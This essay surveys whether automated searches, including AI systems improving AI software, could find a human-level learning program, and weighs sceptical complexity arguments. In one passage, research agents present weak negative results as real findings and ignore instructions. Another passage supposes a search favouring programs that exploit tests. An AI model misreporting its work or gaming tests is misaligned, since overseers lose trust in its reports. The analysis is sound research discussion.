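Large language models are the most impressive programs that gradient descent has produced, but people designed part of each one. For GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, they chose the architecture, a version of the transformer that Google researchers had invented in 2017. They also chose the objective, predicting the next piece of a text from what comes before, and supplied about 300 billion such pieces, nearly all written by people. Gradient descent found the 175 billion numbers that make the network work.

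At 16 bits each, those numbers take up more than 400 times as much space as the human genome. The part that people wrote is much smaller. nanoGPT, the programmer Andrej Karpathy's teaching version of such a model, has about 300 lines of code for the network and another 300 for training it, though like a genome it depends on a lot of machinery outside itself. Turing's hope that a child's mind would need little built-in mechanism looks more plausible for these models than in biology.

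GPT-3 could pick up a simple new task from a few examples in its input, while its 175 billion parameters stayed fixed. Nobody programmed this ability. It was a by-product of a search for a good predictor of text, so a search can find a program that does some learning without anyone specifying how it should learn.

But language models are trained on text written by people, which already contained much of what the models learn about reasoning and the world. Evolution had no such text. The success of language models is strong evidence that, given a good learning program and a record of human thought, gradient descent can find enormous, capable programs that nobody could write. Whether a search could also find the learning program is a separate question that depends on other evidence.

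### Searching for the learning program

The computer scientist Jeff Clune made the best-known case for automating this part too in *AI-GAs* (2019). He describes the usual route to general AI as a manual one, in which researchers first discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then have to combine them. He lists dozens of candidates, including attention, memory and planning, and notes that the most ambitious combinations so far had used perhaps six to thirteen. The building blocks interact, so a version of one that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest, and no one knows how many are still missing.

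Clune proposes an "AI-generating algorithm" that would discover on its own the parts of an intelligent system and how to combine them. It would have to search for network architectures, the rules by which the networks learn, and environments worth learning in. He considers the environments the hardest of the three to find and the least studied.

His main evidence was the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. They then wrote programs to detect features such as edges and left the rest to learning. From about 2012 they let networks learn the whole task, with better results. When he wrote, automated searches had also produced the best architectures on two well-known image tests. He also appealed to evolution, as Moravec and Chalmers had, but acknowledged that it used an unfathomable amount of computation. He thought the automated route was more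 likely to reach general AI first, but was highly uncertain.

Developments since then have not closely matched his prediction. The language models that came to dominate the field use the transformer, which people designed. The trend he described has held up better for learning rules, where the strongest result appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

### A learning rule discovered by machine

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind searched for a new way of doing reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. People normally write the rule that determines how an agent changes after each experience. Here a separate neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change.

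The meta-network starts with random numbers, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents learn under it, each in its own environment. The outer search measures their performance and calculates how a small change to the meta-network would have improved it. This is gradient descent again, applied to the learning rule by tracing the effect of each of its numbers through the agents' learning. The agents also make extra predictions whose meaning the designers left undefined. The search finds a use for these, and some turned out to be predictions of large rewards.

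The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) gives its Atari score as 13.86, higher than the scores of earlier human-designed rules. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. Disco57 also did well in environments that were new to it, and the team then produced a stronger rule, Disco103, from 103 environments.

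*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) reports that the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's specialised AI chips for 60 hours, and that Disco57 needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form. This is little compared with a search that needs three years per candidate. It was possible because agents can learn these games quickly and the outer search had gradients to follow.

The result is also part of a steady improvement. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al.) reported a rule found using only toy environments. The rule carried over to Atari, but its performance there was only respectable.

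Independent tests have had more mixed results. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) compared Disco103 on small, controlled tasks with DQN, a standard rule that people designed about a decade earlier. In one task, the effect of the agent's actions suddenly reversed, and Disco103 seemed to recover much better. But DQN was training on a larger store of old experience, which the reversal had made misleading. When both had the same amount of storage, DQN did slightly better. In another task, where the reward appears only after a long series of correct moves, Disco103 solved 12 of 15 runs when 12 moves were required, and two older rules solved 11 each. None of the three was reliable when more moves were required.

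Gaspard compared the same two rules on six small tasks. DQN did better on four and Disco103 on two. The agents were much smaller than DeepMind's and had far less practice, so this is weak evidence about how Disco103 performs at DeepMind's scale, but it suggests that Disco103's advantage depends on the conditions.

The same experiments also addressed generating the environments, which Clune thought was the hardest part. Gaspard replaced the human-designed games with sixteen games made from random neural networks, chosen from a larger set because an ordinary learning program could make progress in them. The resulting rule beat its untrained starting point on all 26 test games, including six designed by people, but it lost to DQN on all six of those. This was a single run with well under a hundredth of Disco57's experience, so the method may still improve.

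Other researchers search over rules written as code. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports a median gain of 39.8% over its own version of a standard rule on 17 tasks, though the gain was about 1% on two of them. People still choose much of the setup for these searches. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), the search varies only the update rule, while the network architecture, optimizer and training loop stay fixed. DeepMind's team likewise chose the environments, the agents' networks and the meta-network's inputs. Outer searches can start with less, as Google's AutoML-Zero did with basic mathematical operations, but then they have more to discover.

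### Will people write the learning program first?

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the outer search is mostly unnecessary. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he accepts that a human-level system will probably come from a learning algorithm that runs for a long time. But he expects people to write that algorithm, with automated search filling in details such as its settings. In his analogy with biology, the genome corresponds to the code that programmers write, a lifetime corresponds to training, and evolution corresponds to the researchers' work of designing the algorithm.

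He can point out that people wrote backpropagation and nearly all the learning algorithms in wide use. The work each trial requires also supports his view. An outer search may have to put a program through its whole education to get one score, whereas a researcher who understands why a program failed can rule out many similar programs without running them. Turing expected his experimenter to use this kind of understanding.

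One reply is that people also used to write vision programs, until learned ones did better, and that a machine has now found a learning rule that beats human designs on a demanding test using Atari games. Byrnes's argument about the computation required still holds, because learning an Atari game takes far less time than growing up. It would be weaker if a search could use small problems to find a rule that also worked on large ones. Oh and colleagues report that their rule did this to some extent, training agents with many more parameters, and on more data, than those in the search. Nobody has shown that this extends to anything like a human education, and a short test would miss abilities that appear only after years of learning.

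For learners that need long training, Byrnes probably has the stronger argument at present. But if people write a few hundred lines and gradient descent finds the trillions of bits that do the thinking, a search has still produced most of the program. The dispute is mainly about who or what writes those few hundred lines, which may be the hardest part to get right.

### Copying the wiring

Modellers can avoid both the outer search and the education by copying an adult brain's wiring diagram, or connectome. The wiring already contains what evolution and learning have produced, so they need to search only for what the diagram leaves out, such as how strongly each type of connection acts or how quickly each type of neuron responds.

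In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues trained a model of part of the fruit fly's visual system to detect motion in video. The model has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but they assumed that neurons of the same type behave alike, which left only 734 unknown numbers to set by gradient descent. They used no recordings of neural activity to fit the model, yet its neurons behaved much as real ones had in 26 earlier studies.

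In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled almost the whole fly brain, more than 125,000 neurons, with one free parameter, the overall strength of a connection. Stimulating the model's sugar-sensing neurons activated the neurons that make a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model does not learn, and it covers a few behaviours such as feeding and grooming, but it required almost no search because it had only one free parameter.

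The method won't always work so well. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that two networks with identical wiring can behave very differently if their neurons have different properties. They used one simulated network to stand in for the real brain and trained another, with the same wiring, to imitate it. The second network often matched the first's behaviour on a task while the activity of its individual neurons was wrong. Adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons corrected this, so a modeller may need some measurements of activity as well as the wiring diagram.

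The main obstacle to copying a human mind is obtaining the wiring diagram. The complete fly connectome, published in 2024, has about 139,000 neurons, and a human brain has some 600,000 times as many. The largest detailed map of mammalian brain tissue, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. Even a full human diagram would show only one adult's brain at one moment. To keep learning, the copy would also need the rules by which connections change, which a wiring diagram does not record.

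## The case for letting AI systems run the search

People who write learning programs can use their understanding of why earlier ones failed. AI systems that read and write code may be able to do the same in an automated search. The search would then no longer have to depend on random changes, most of which break a program, or on the limited number of people who can improve AI software. When the search finds a better AI system, that system can propose the next round of changes.

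In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could set off an "intelligence explosion". The modern version of the argument starts from a much weaker AI system, which only has to suggest a good change now and then because a computer can test every suggestion and discard the failures.

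### Language models in place of random mutation

Google DeepMind built the best-known searches of this kind, FunSearch (2023) and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025). To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs. In each round, AlphaEvolve gives a language model some of the best programs so far, along with any advice from the user, and the model writes modified versions. AlphaEvolve scores these and keeps the better ones for the next round.

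Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, explain the benefit of searching among programs with a puzzle: draw as many lines as possible between 50 points without making a triangle or a loop of four lines. There are 1,225 possible lines, and so about 10³⁶⁹ possible drawings. An ordinary search adds or removes one line at a time, and tends to get stuck on a messy drawing that no single change improves. AlphaEvolve can instead change programs that make drawings. The best drawing has 175 lines and is so regular that a short program can produce it, whereas many of the messy ones probably have no short program. A search among short programs may therefore avoid many of the dead ends.

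Asking a language model for a new program takes much more time and computation than scoring a drawing, so for most of these problems AlphaEvolve looks for programs that do their own searching. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and its score is the best answer it reaches. One request to the language model can set off millions of quick trials. This is another case of an outer search containing an inner one, but here the inner search lasts minutes instead of years.

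FunSearch could change only a single function of 10 to 20 lines, and it needed millions of samples from small language models. AlphaEvolve changes whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. FunSearch also gained nothing from larger language models, while AlphaEvolve gets better results with more capable ones, so progress in AI also improves the search.

### Where AlphaEvolve did well and where it struggled

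Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them, beat it on several and fell short on others.

One success concerned Kakeya sets. A Kakeya set is a collection of points on a grid that contains a complete line in every direction, and the challenge is to use as few points as possible. Every coordinate of the grid has the same prime number of possible values, and a line that leaves one edge comes back at the opposite edge. AlphaEvolve produced a program that builds such sets by a general method. Good scores on the grids it had tried did not prove that the method always works, so the researchers gave the program to Deep Think, another Google system, which derived a proof and a formula for the number of points. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer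 can check line by line.

People still chose the problems, wrote the evaluators and decided what to do with the results, though preparing a problem took at most a few hours on average. Georgiev and colleagues think experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with older methods. AlphaEvolve did best on problems where the score changed smoothly and sometimes struggled on others.

On one of the easier problems, a search using a cheap language model beat the published result for a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the same model never found the most elaborate constructions. Searches that used only an expensive model sometimes did worse than searches that also used a cheap one, perhaps because the weaker model's suggestions kept the candidates more varied.

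DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve, which runs on the language model Gemini, to slightly speed up the training of Gemini's successors. According to the company's 2025 announcement, the search found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which make up most of the work in a neural network. This made that piece of code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

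Unlike AlphaEvolve, which changes other programs, the Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own code. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described this system in 2025. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model together with the code that lets it read files, run commands and edit software. Clune had called for AI-generating algorithms in 2019, and the Darwin Gödel Machine was a small step towards one.

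The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the new version was better. Such proofs are impractical for real software, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. Their search starts with an archive of one simple agent. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores. A language model reads the record of a task the agent failed and suggests an improvement, and the agent then makes that change to its own code. If the new agent still works, the search scores it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. Weaker agents stay in the archive too, since one of them may lead to a better agent.

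After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements were ones a competent engineer might think of, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or writing several solutions and choosing the best.

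Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that much of the system never changed. The agents could not retrain the language model they relied on, and the tests and the rule for picking the next agent stayed the same. In effect, the search found better tools for a fixed language model. Newer models have since scored well above 50% in simple agents that people wrote, so on this test better models have mattered more than better tools.

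### How much AI research the systems already do

To improve the language model itself, an AI system would have to do AI research. AI companies have begun to measure how much of this research their systems do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that could write and edit whole files. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI system Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the figure depends on Claude's judgement of its own work.

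In the same month, OpenAI, which aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This was again the company's own measurement. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

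OpenAI's researchers use AI systems much more than they did. A chart reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. But the chart measures spending, and research may not have sped up as much.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up work vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff thought Claude made them about four times as productive, but describes that estimate as very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Such self-estimates can be badly wrong, as in a 2025 METR trial where experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI but believed it had made them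 about 20% faster.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a more independent test. A few machine-written papers had already done well in blind peer review, but a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. Reviewers are also inconsistent. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

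Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, further credits for experiments and full access to the web, where the papers had not yet appeared. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

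They rejected both machine-made papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also ignored instructions about length, so neither paper met the conference's requirements.

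The agents regularly asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and none of the reviews recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research, and they stopped hours early with more than half of the language-model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

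Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew a machine had written them. Six days is also much less time than the authors had taken, and AI companies have released stronger models since. Still, the scores were far too low for acceptance. The agents' worst failures were in judging when a question had been answered and when to start again, which are important skills for running a search.

Agents do better when a computer can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues mention several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts. One is the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The evidence on this task is mixed, however. The news site The Decoder describes a METR test in which six AI models, each with up to $10,000, made only small contributions to a version that people had already made 33 times faster to train, in 82 steps. METR estimated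 very roughly that each 1% improvement had taken people 16 hours of work, and the contributors it interviewed said most of their time had gone into ideas that failed.

### When software progress would sustain itself

*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) asks whether progress would get faster and faster, even without new computer chips, if AI systems could do every part of AI research. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find further improvements sooner. But they would find the easiest improvements first, so each new one would take more work.

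They illustrate this with a simplified example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. The table shows what happens if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, or only one and a half times as many.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers (3 times as many each time) | Months | Papers (1.5 times as many each time) | Months |
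|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

With the threefold increase, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, and progress fizzles out. With the smaller increase, each doubling takes 25% less time, and any number of them would fit into eight months. Physical limits would eventually stop this, but perhaps only after enormous progress. Research gets harder in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last.

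Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number *r*, how many times the software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. If each doubling of the software takes *k* times as much research as the last, *r* is 1/log₂ *k*, which is about 0.6 for the slow case in the table and 1.7 for the fast one.

Past human research gives a rough idea of *r*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated 0.8 for computer chess and 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4). Eth and Davidson argue that such figures leave out some kinds of improvement. Their own best guess for AI software, which they stress is very uncertain, is between 1 and 4.

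These estimates have a serious problem. Researchers made this progress while their computing power was growing quickly, so better hardware may explain some of it. Research also uses a lot of computation. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only 10%. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend much of their time waiting for results.

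Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computation experiments need, and that small experiments can often predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models that used less than a thousandth as much computation. This answer is reasonable for properties that change smoothly with scale, but some ideas may be useful only in large models.

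The condition on *r* also applies only once AI systems can replace every remote research worker at a leading AI company. Such systems would already be close to a human-equivalent program, at least for work done on a computer. So most of the search would be over before this feedback reached full strength, and a high *r* is weak evidence that the search will get that far.

Partial automation could help sooner. If AI systems took over 95% of research tasks, people could spend all their time on the remaining 5%, which would get twenty times as much human effort as before. That would help a great deal if the remaining tasks needed only more effort, but much less if they needed more experiments or a new idea.

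### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that rapid self-improvement could last, because good ideas become harder to find in most fields. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but only because research effort grew enough to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad expects AI systems doing research to face the same difficulty, since it comes from the problem rather than from who works on it.

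He also expects bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, the whole process is only ten times faster. Exponential growth in computing power has also often led to only linear improvement, as in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

Diminishing returns don't rule out acceleration, however. In Thorstad's own example of computer chips, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled a little over four times, which implies an *r* of about 5. If each generation of chips had been able to do the research for the next by itself, progress would have accelerated even though the research was getting harder. The bottlenecks are a stronger objection, because *r* is a poor guide to work that nobody has managed to automate.

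The claim Thorstad disputes, that machines will quickly become far more intelligent than people, is also more ambitious than the one at issue here. He grants for the sake of argument that machines might approach human intelligence, and he accepts that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. How much his argument counts against a search for a human-equivalent program therefore depends on how far beyond current knowledge that program lies, which nobody knows.

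### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the current strength of the feedback. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without extra people or chips if the product of three quantities was greater than 1:

- **The return to research.** AI software has become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has also tripled, so they set this at 1.
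- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** The index rises by about 6.5 points each time software efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant *e*).
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point on the index, and there is almost no direct evidence for it.

The last quantity would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least about 15% more productive.

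They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, productivity rises by about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The product of the three quantities is then just under 0.6. If AI only doubles researchers' productivity, the increase is about 4% per point and the product is below 0.3.

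These are averages over a period in which AI systems were probably becoming more useful for research. If the entire fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, well above the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

The threshold for self-sustaining feedback matters less for the search than for an intelligence explosion. Below it, progress would slow if people stopped adding researchers and chips, but people are still adding both. AI systems could help them reach a human-equivalent program without ever crossing the threshold.

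### Human-equivalent or merely capable

Even a self-sustaining loop might not lead to a human-equivalent program. The loop only needs AI systems to get better at improving AI software, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that the systems could do this without improving as quickly at other things. Cunningham and colleagues expect faster progress on tasks where a computer can easily check the answer, such as programming and parts of mathematics.

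Progress in AI software could also come in spurts. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half the computation. If AI systems eliminated the computation in one step, the total would fall by half, then stop falling until somebody improved the other step. Some improvements also have a limit. Code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

So far, the results fit this pattern. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved things a computer could score, while the agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues failed to judge whether their own research was good. Anthropic does have some evidence that its systems' judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues report that when the company compared decisions about AI research, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. But choosing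 well at one point in a project is easier than planning months of work and noticing when the plan has failed.

An optimist can reply that the AI system running the search need not be human-equivalent itself. A system that was good only at AI research might discover a way to learn from as few examples as people need, and a program that learned this way could then acquire the missing abilities. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of spillover is possible. But a search that relies on its existing tests could discard such a program, because it may score badly at first and lose to one that merely exploits the tests.

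## The case that no feasible search could find it

Each of the three cases for automated search depends on the search doing vastly better than trying programs one by one. Some sceptics think no search could do well enough to find anything as complicated as a human mind, and a few have offered mathematical proofs. A search that tries every program is a useful baseline because the amount of computation it needs is easy to calculate.

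### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that works on any problem where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. It runs every possible program, but each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time, so a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth as much time as a 10-bit one.

One way to organise the search is in rounds:

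1. In round *k*, run each program of *L* bits for 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps. In round 20, for example, a 5-bit program gets 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps and a 20-bit program gets one.
2. Check the output of every program that finishes.
3. If no output passes, go on to round *k* + 1, which gives every program twice as long.

In round *k*, a program *L* bits long runs for up to 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ steps. The whole round takes at most about 2ᵏ steps if no program is the beginning of another, because the programs' shares then can't add up to more than the whole. A program that needs *T* steps finishes in the first round where 2ᵏ⁻ᴸ is at least *T*, and that round takes about 2ᴸ × *T* steps. All the earlier rounds together take less than that, so the total number of steps the search needs to find the program is within a small factor of 2ᴸ × *T*.

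The supercomputer El Capitan can do about 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, or roughly 2⁸⁵. If each step takes one operation, a year's search could find a program that runs for a billion steps (about 2³⁰) only if the program was no longer than about 55 bits. There are 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible programs of 300 bits, the length of 38 characters of text. Searching for one of them would take El Capitan more than 10⁵⁴ times the age of the universe, even if the program finished in a single step. In the same time, a machine a trillion times faster could find programs only 40 bits longer.

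Baum's estimate of 80 million bits for the program in human DNA is far beyond this limit. If each candidate also needed three years of learning at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or about 2⁷⁶ operations, a year on El Capitan would be enough to search only for programs of about nine bits.

Levin's search is slower than the best possible method by at most a constant factor, because the best method is a program that the search eventually runs. But if that method is 300 bits long, the constant could be about 10⁹⁰. Levin (2022) recalls in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov found this kind of optimality too abstract.

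Levin himself doubts that the constant has to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees yet prove Fermat's Theorem, so they must have an efficient, general way of guessing. Each bit a programming language wastes doubles the search time, and he suspects that brains use a language that wastes very few, though he calls this "just a feeling". Even if he is right, somebody would have to find that language before a computer could search in it. A language in which a human-equivalent program took only 50 bits would already have to contain nearly everything specific to minds.

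Like any enumeration, Levin's search learns nothing from near misses, so its cost is no proof that better-informed searches must fail.

### A theorem about human-like behaviour

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make a much stronger claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They grant that human thought is a kind of computation, so they accept that a suitable program exists. But they say they have proved that producing one is intractable, meaning it is possible in principle but the number of steps required grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. For a problem of size *n* = 100, *n*² steps is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ steps is about 10³⁰.

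In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr Ingenia, wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any method of machine learning, including ones nobody has invented yet. Her only limit is that the finished program must fit into *K* bits of memory.

They call her task AI-by-Learning. She must find a program *A* that satisfies

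Pr[*A*(*s*) is in *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the chance that a random choice would look human. The extra term ε(*n*) may be small, as long as it shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 are human-like in any given situation. A random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so if *n* is 100 and ε is 1/*n*², Dr Ingenia's program needs to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Her method for finding such a program may fail on most attempts, provided its chance of success also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

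The proof connects this task to an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is promised that either some fast program of at most *k* bits predicts the labels perfectly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver must work out which is true.

The puzzle is NP-hard, although the wide gap between the two cases makes it sound easy. This follows from a result in Hirahara's 2022 paper, *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. NP is the class of problems whose answers a computer can check in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

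The argument then runs by contradiction:

1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has an efficient method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, and treat its strings as situations and its 0s and 1s as behaviours.
3. Run her method on the examples several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, the answer is "perfect". Otherwise the answer is "chance".
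5. This would solve an NP-hard puzzle efficiently, so her method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its broad abilities, such as language or reasoning. They call existing systems "decoys". They think better systems may follow but will still go wrong "in exponentially many situations", and that people overlook this because the tests they use are too easy. They also argue that engineers could not build each ability separately and then combine them, because if both steps were tractable, together they would be a tractable way to build the whole mind, which they argue does not exist.

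They mainly criticize the claim that human-level AI is inevitable and the habit of treating AI systems as models of the mind. They argue that nobody can say the search for human-level AI is bound to succeed unless there is a tractable way to carry it out. They still want psychologists to use ideas from computing, for example to rule out a theory of memory that would require impossibly long calculations.

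Van Rooij and Guest restated the case for psychologists in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that people can reason, communicate and plan in an unlimited range of situations, and that AI systems can't realistically scale that far however much data they consume. They add that careful tests, or even common-sense questions, are enough to expose these systems as decoys. According to Radboud University's announcement of the article, they compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anybody understood the tides. The comparison is a good reason not to confuse prediction with explanation, but an automated search could succeed by finding a program that works, even if nobody understood it.

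### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) argues that the theorem is about a different problem from the one in its authors' conclusion. His reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

Dr Ingenia's examples are supposed to come from people, but in the proof her method receives whatever examples the puzzle supplies, and these may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on such examples. It would then not solve the puzzle, and there would be no contradiction. The proof works only if her method must succeed on every source of examples that a computer can imitate efficiently.

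That is a much harder task, and theoretical computer scientists often define learning that way. In the standard model, as Hirahara and Nanashima (2021) describe it, a learner must handle every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute and every distribution of examples. Theorists have long known that no efficient method is likely to do this.

Guerzhoy shows the problem by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no efficient method can learn to label those photographs. But a neural network learned to do so in 2012. To answer the possible objection that such networks still make strange mistakes, he gives the simpler example of telling whether an image is brighter or darker than a fixed average. The proof would apply equally to this task, although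 a program only has to add up the brightness of the pixels.

He compares the mistake to assuming that a particular logic puzzle is hard because such puzzles are hard in general. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a long list of conditions is NP-hard in general, but there is a fast method if each condition involves only two of the values. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard requires examining that puzzle, and van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

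Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and speakers mostly produce grammatical sentences. Van Rooij stresses that the theorem covers only sources that a computer can sample in polynomial time. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction excludes very little, since a computer can also produce endless gibberish in polynomial time.

The theorem's defenders could try to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, people can follow algorithms with pen and paper, including ones that encrypt a message with a secret key, and no program could learn to predict the encrypted text without the key. But another person couldn't predict it either, so this is no obstacle to a human-equivalent program, which just needs to be able to carry out the encryption. It also isn't obvious that people can execute every possible algorithm, as Guerzhoy points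 out. If they mostly use known ones, a learner could find those algorithms in its training data.

Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, and it defeats the theorem as a claim about minds. A proof about human behaviour would need a mathematical description of that behaviour, which nobody has. But Guerzhoy acknowledges that his objection doesn't show that learning such behaviour is feasible.

### Which sceptical arguments are about search

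Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts arguments that language models can't reach human-level language into five kinds, which have very different consequences for an automated search.

| What the sceptic claims about human-level language | Consequence for a search, if true |
|---|---|
| It is uncomputable | There is no program to find |
| It is computable, but takes too long to compute | The program exists but is too slow to use |
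| It is fast to compute, but a model can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | The program exists, but learning from data won't find it |
| Models of this type can't represent it | People should search among other programs |
| It is not a computational process at all | There is no program to find |

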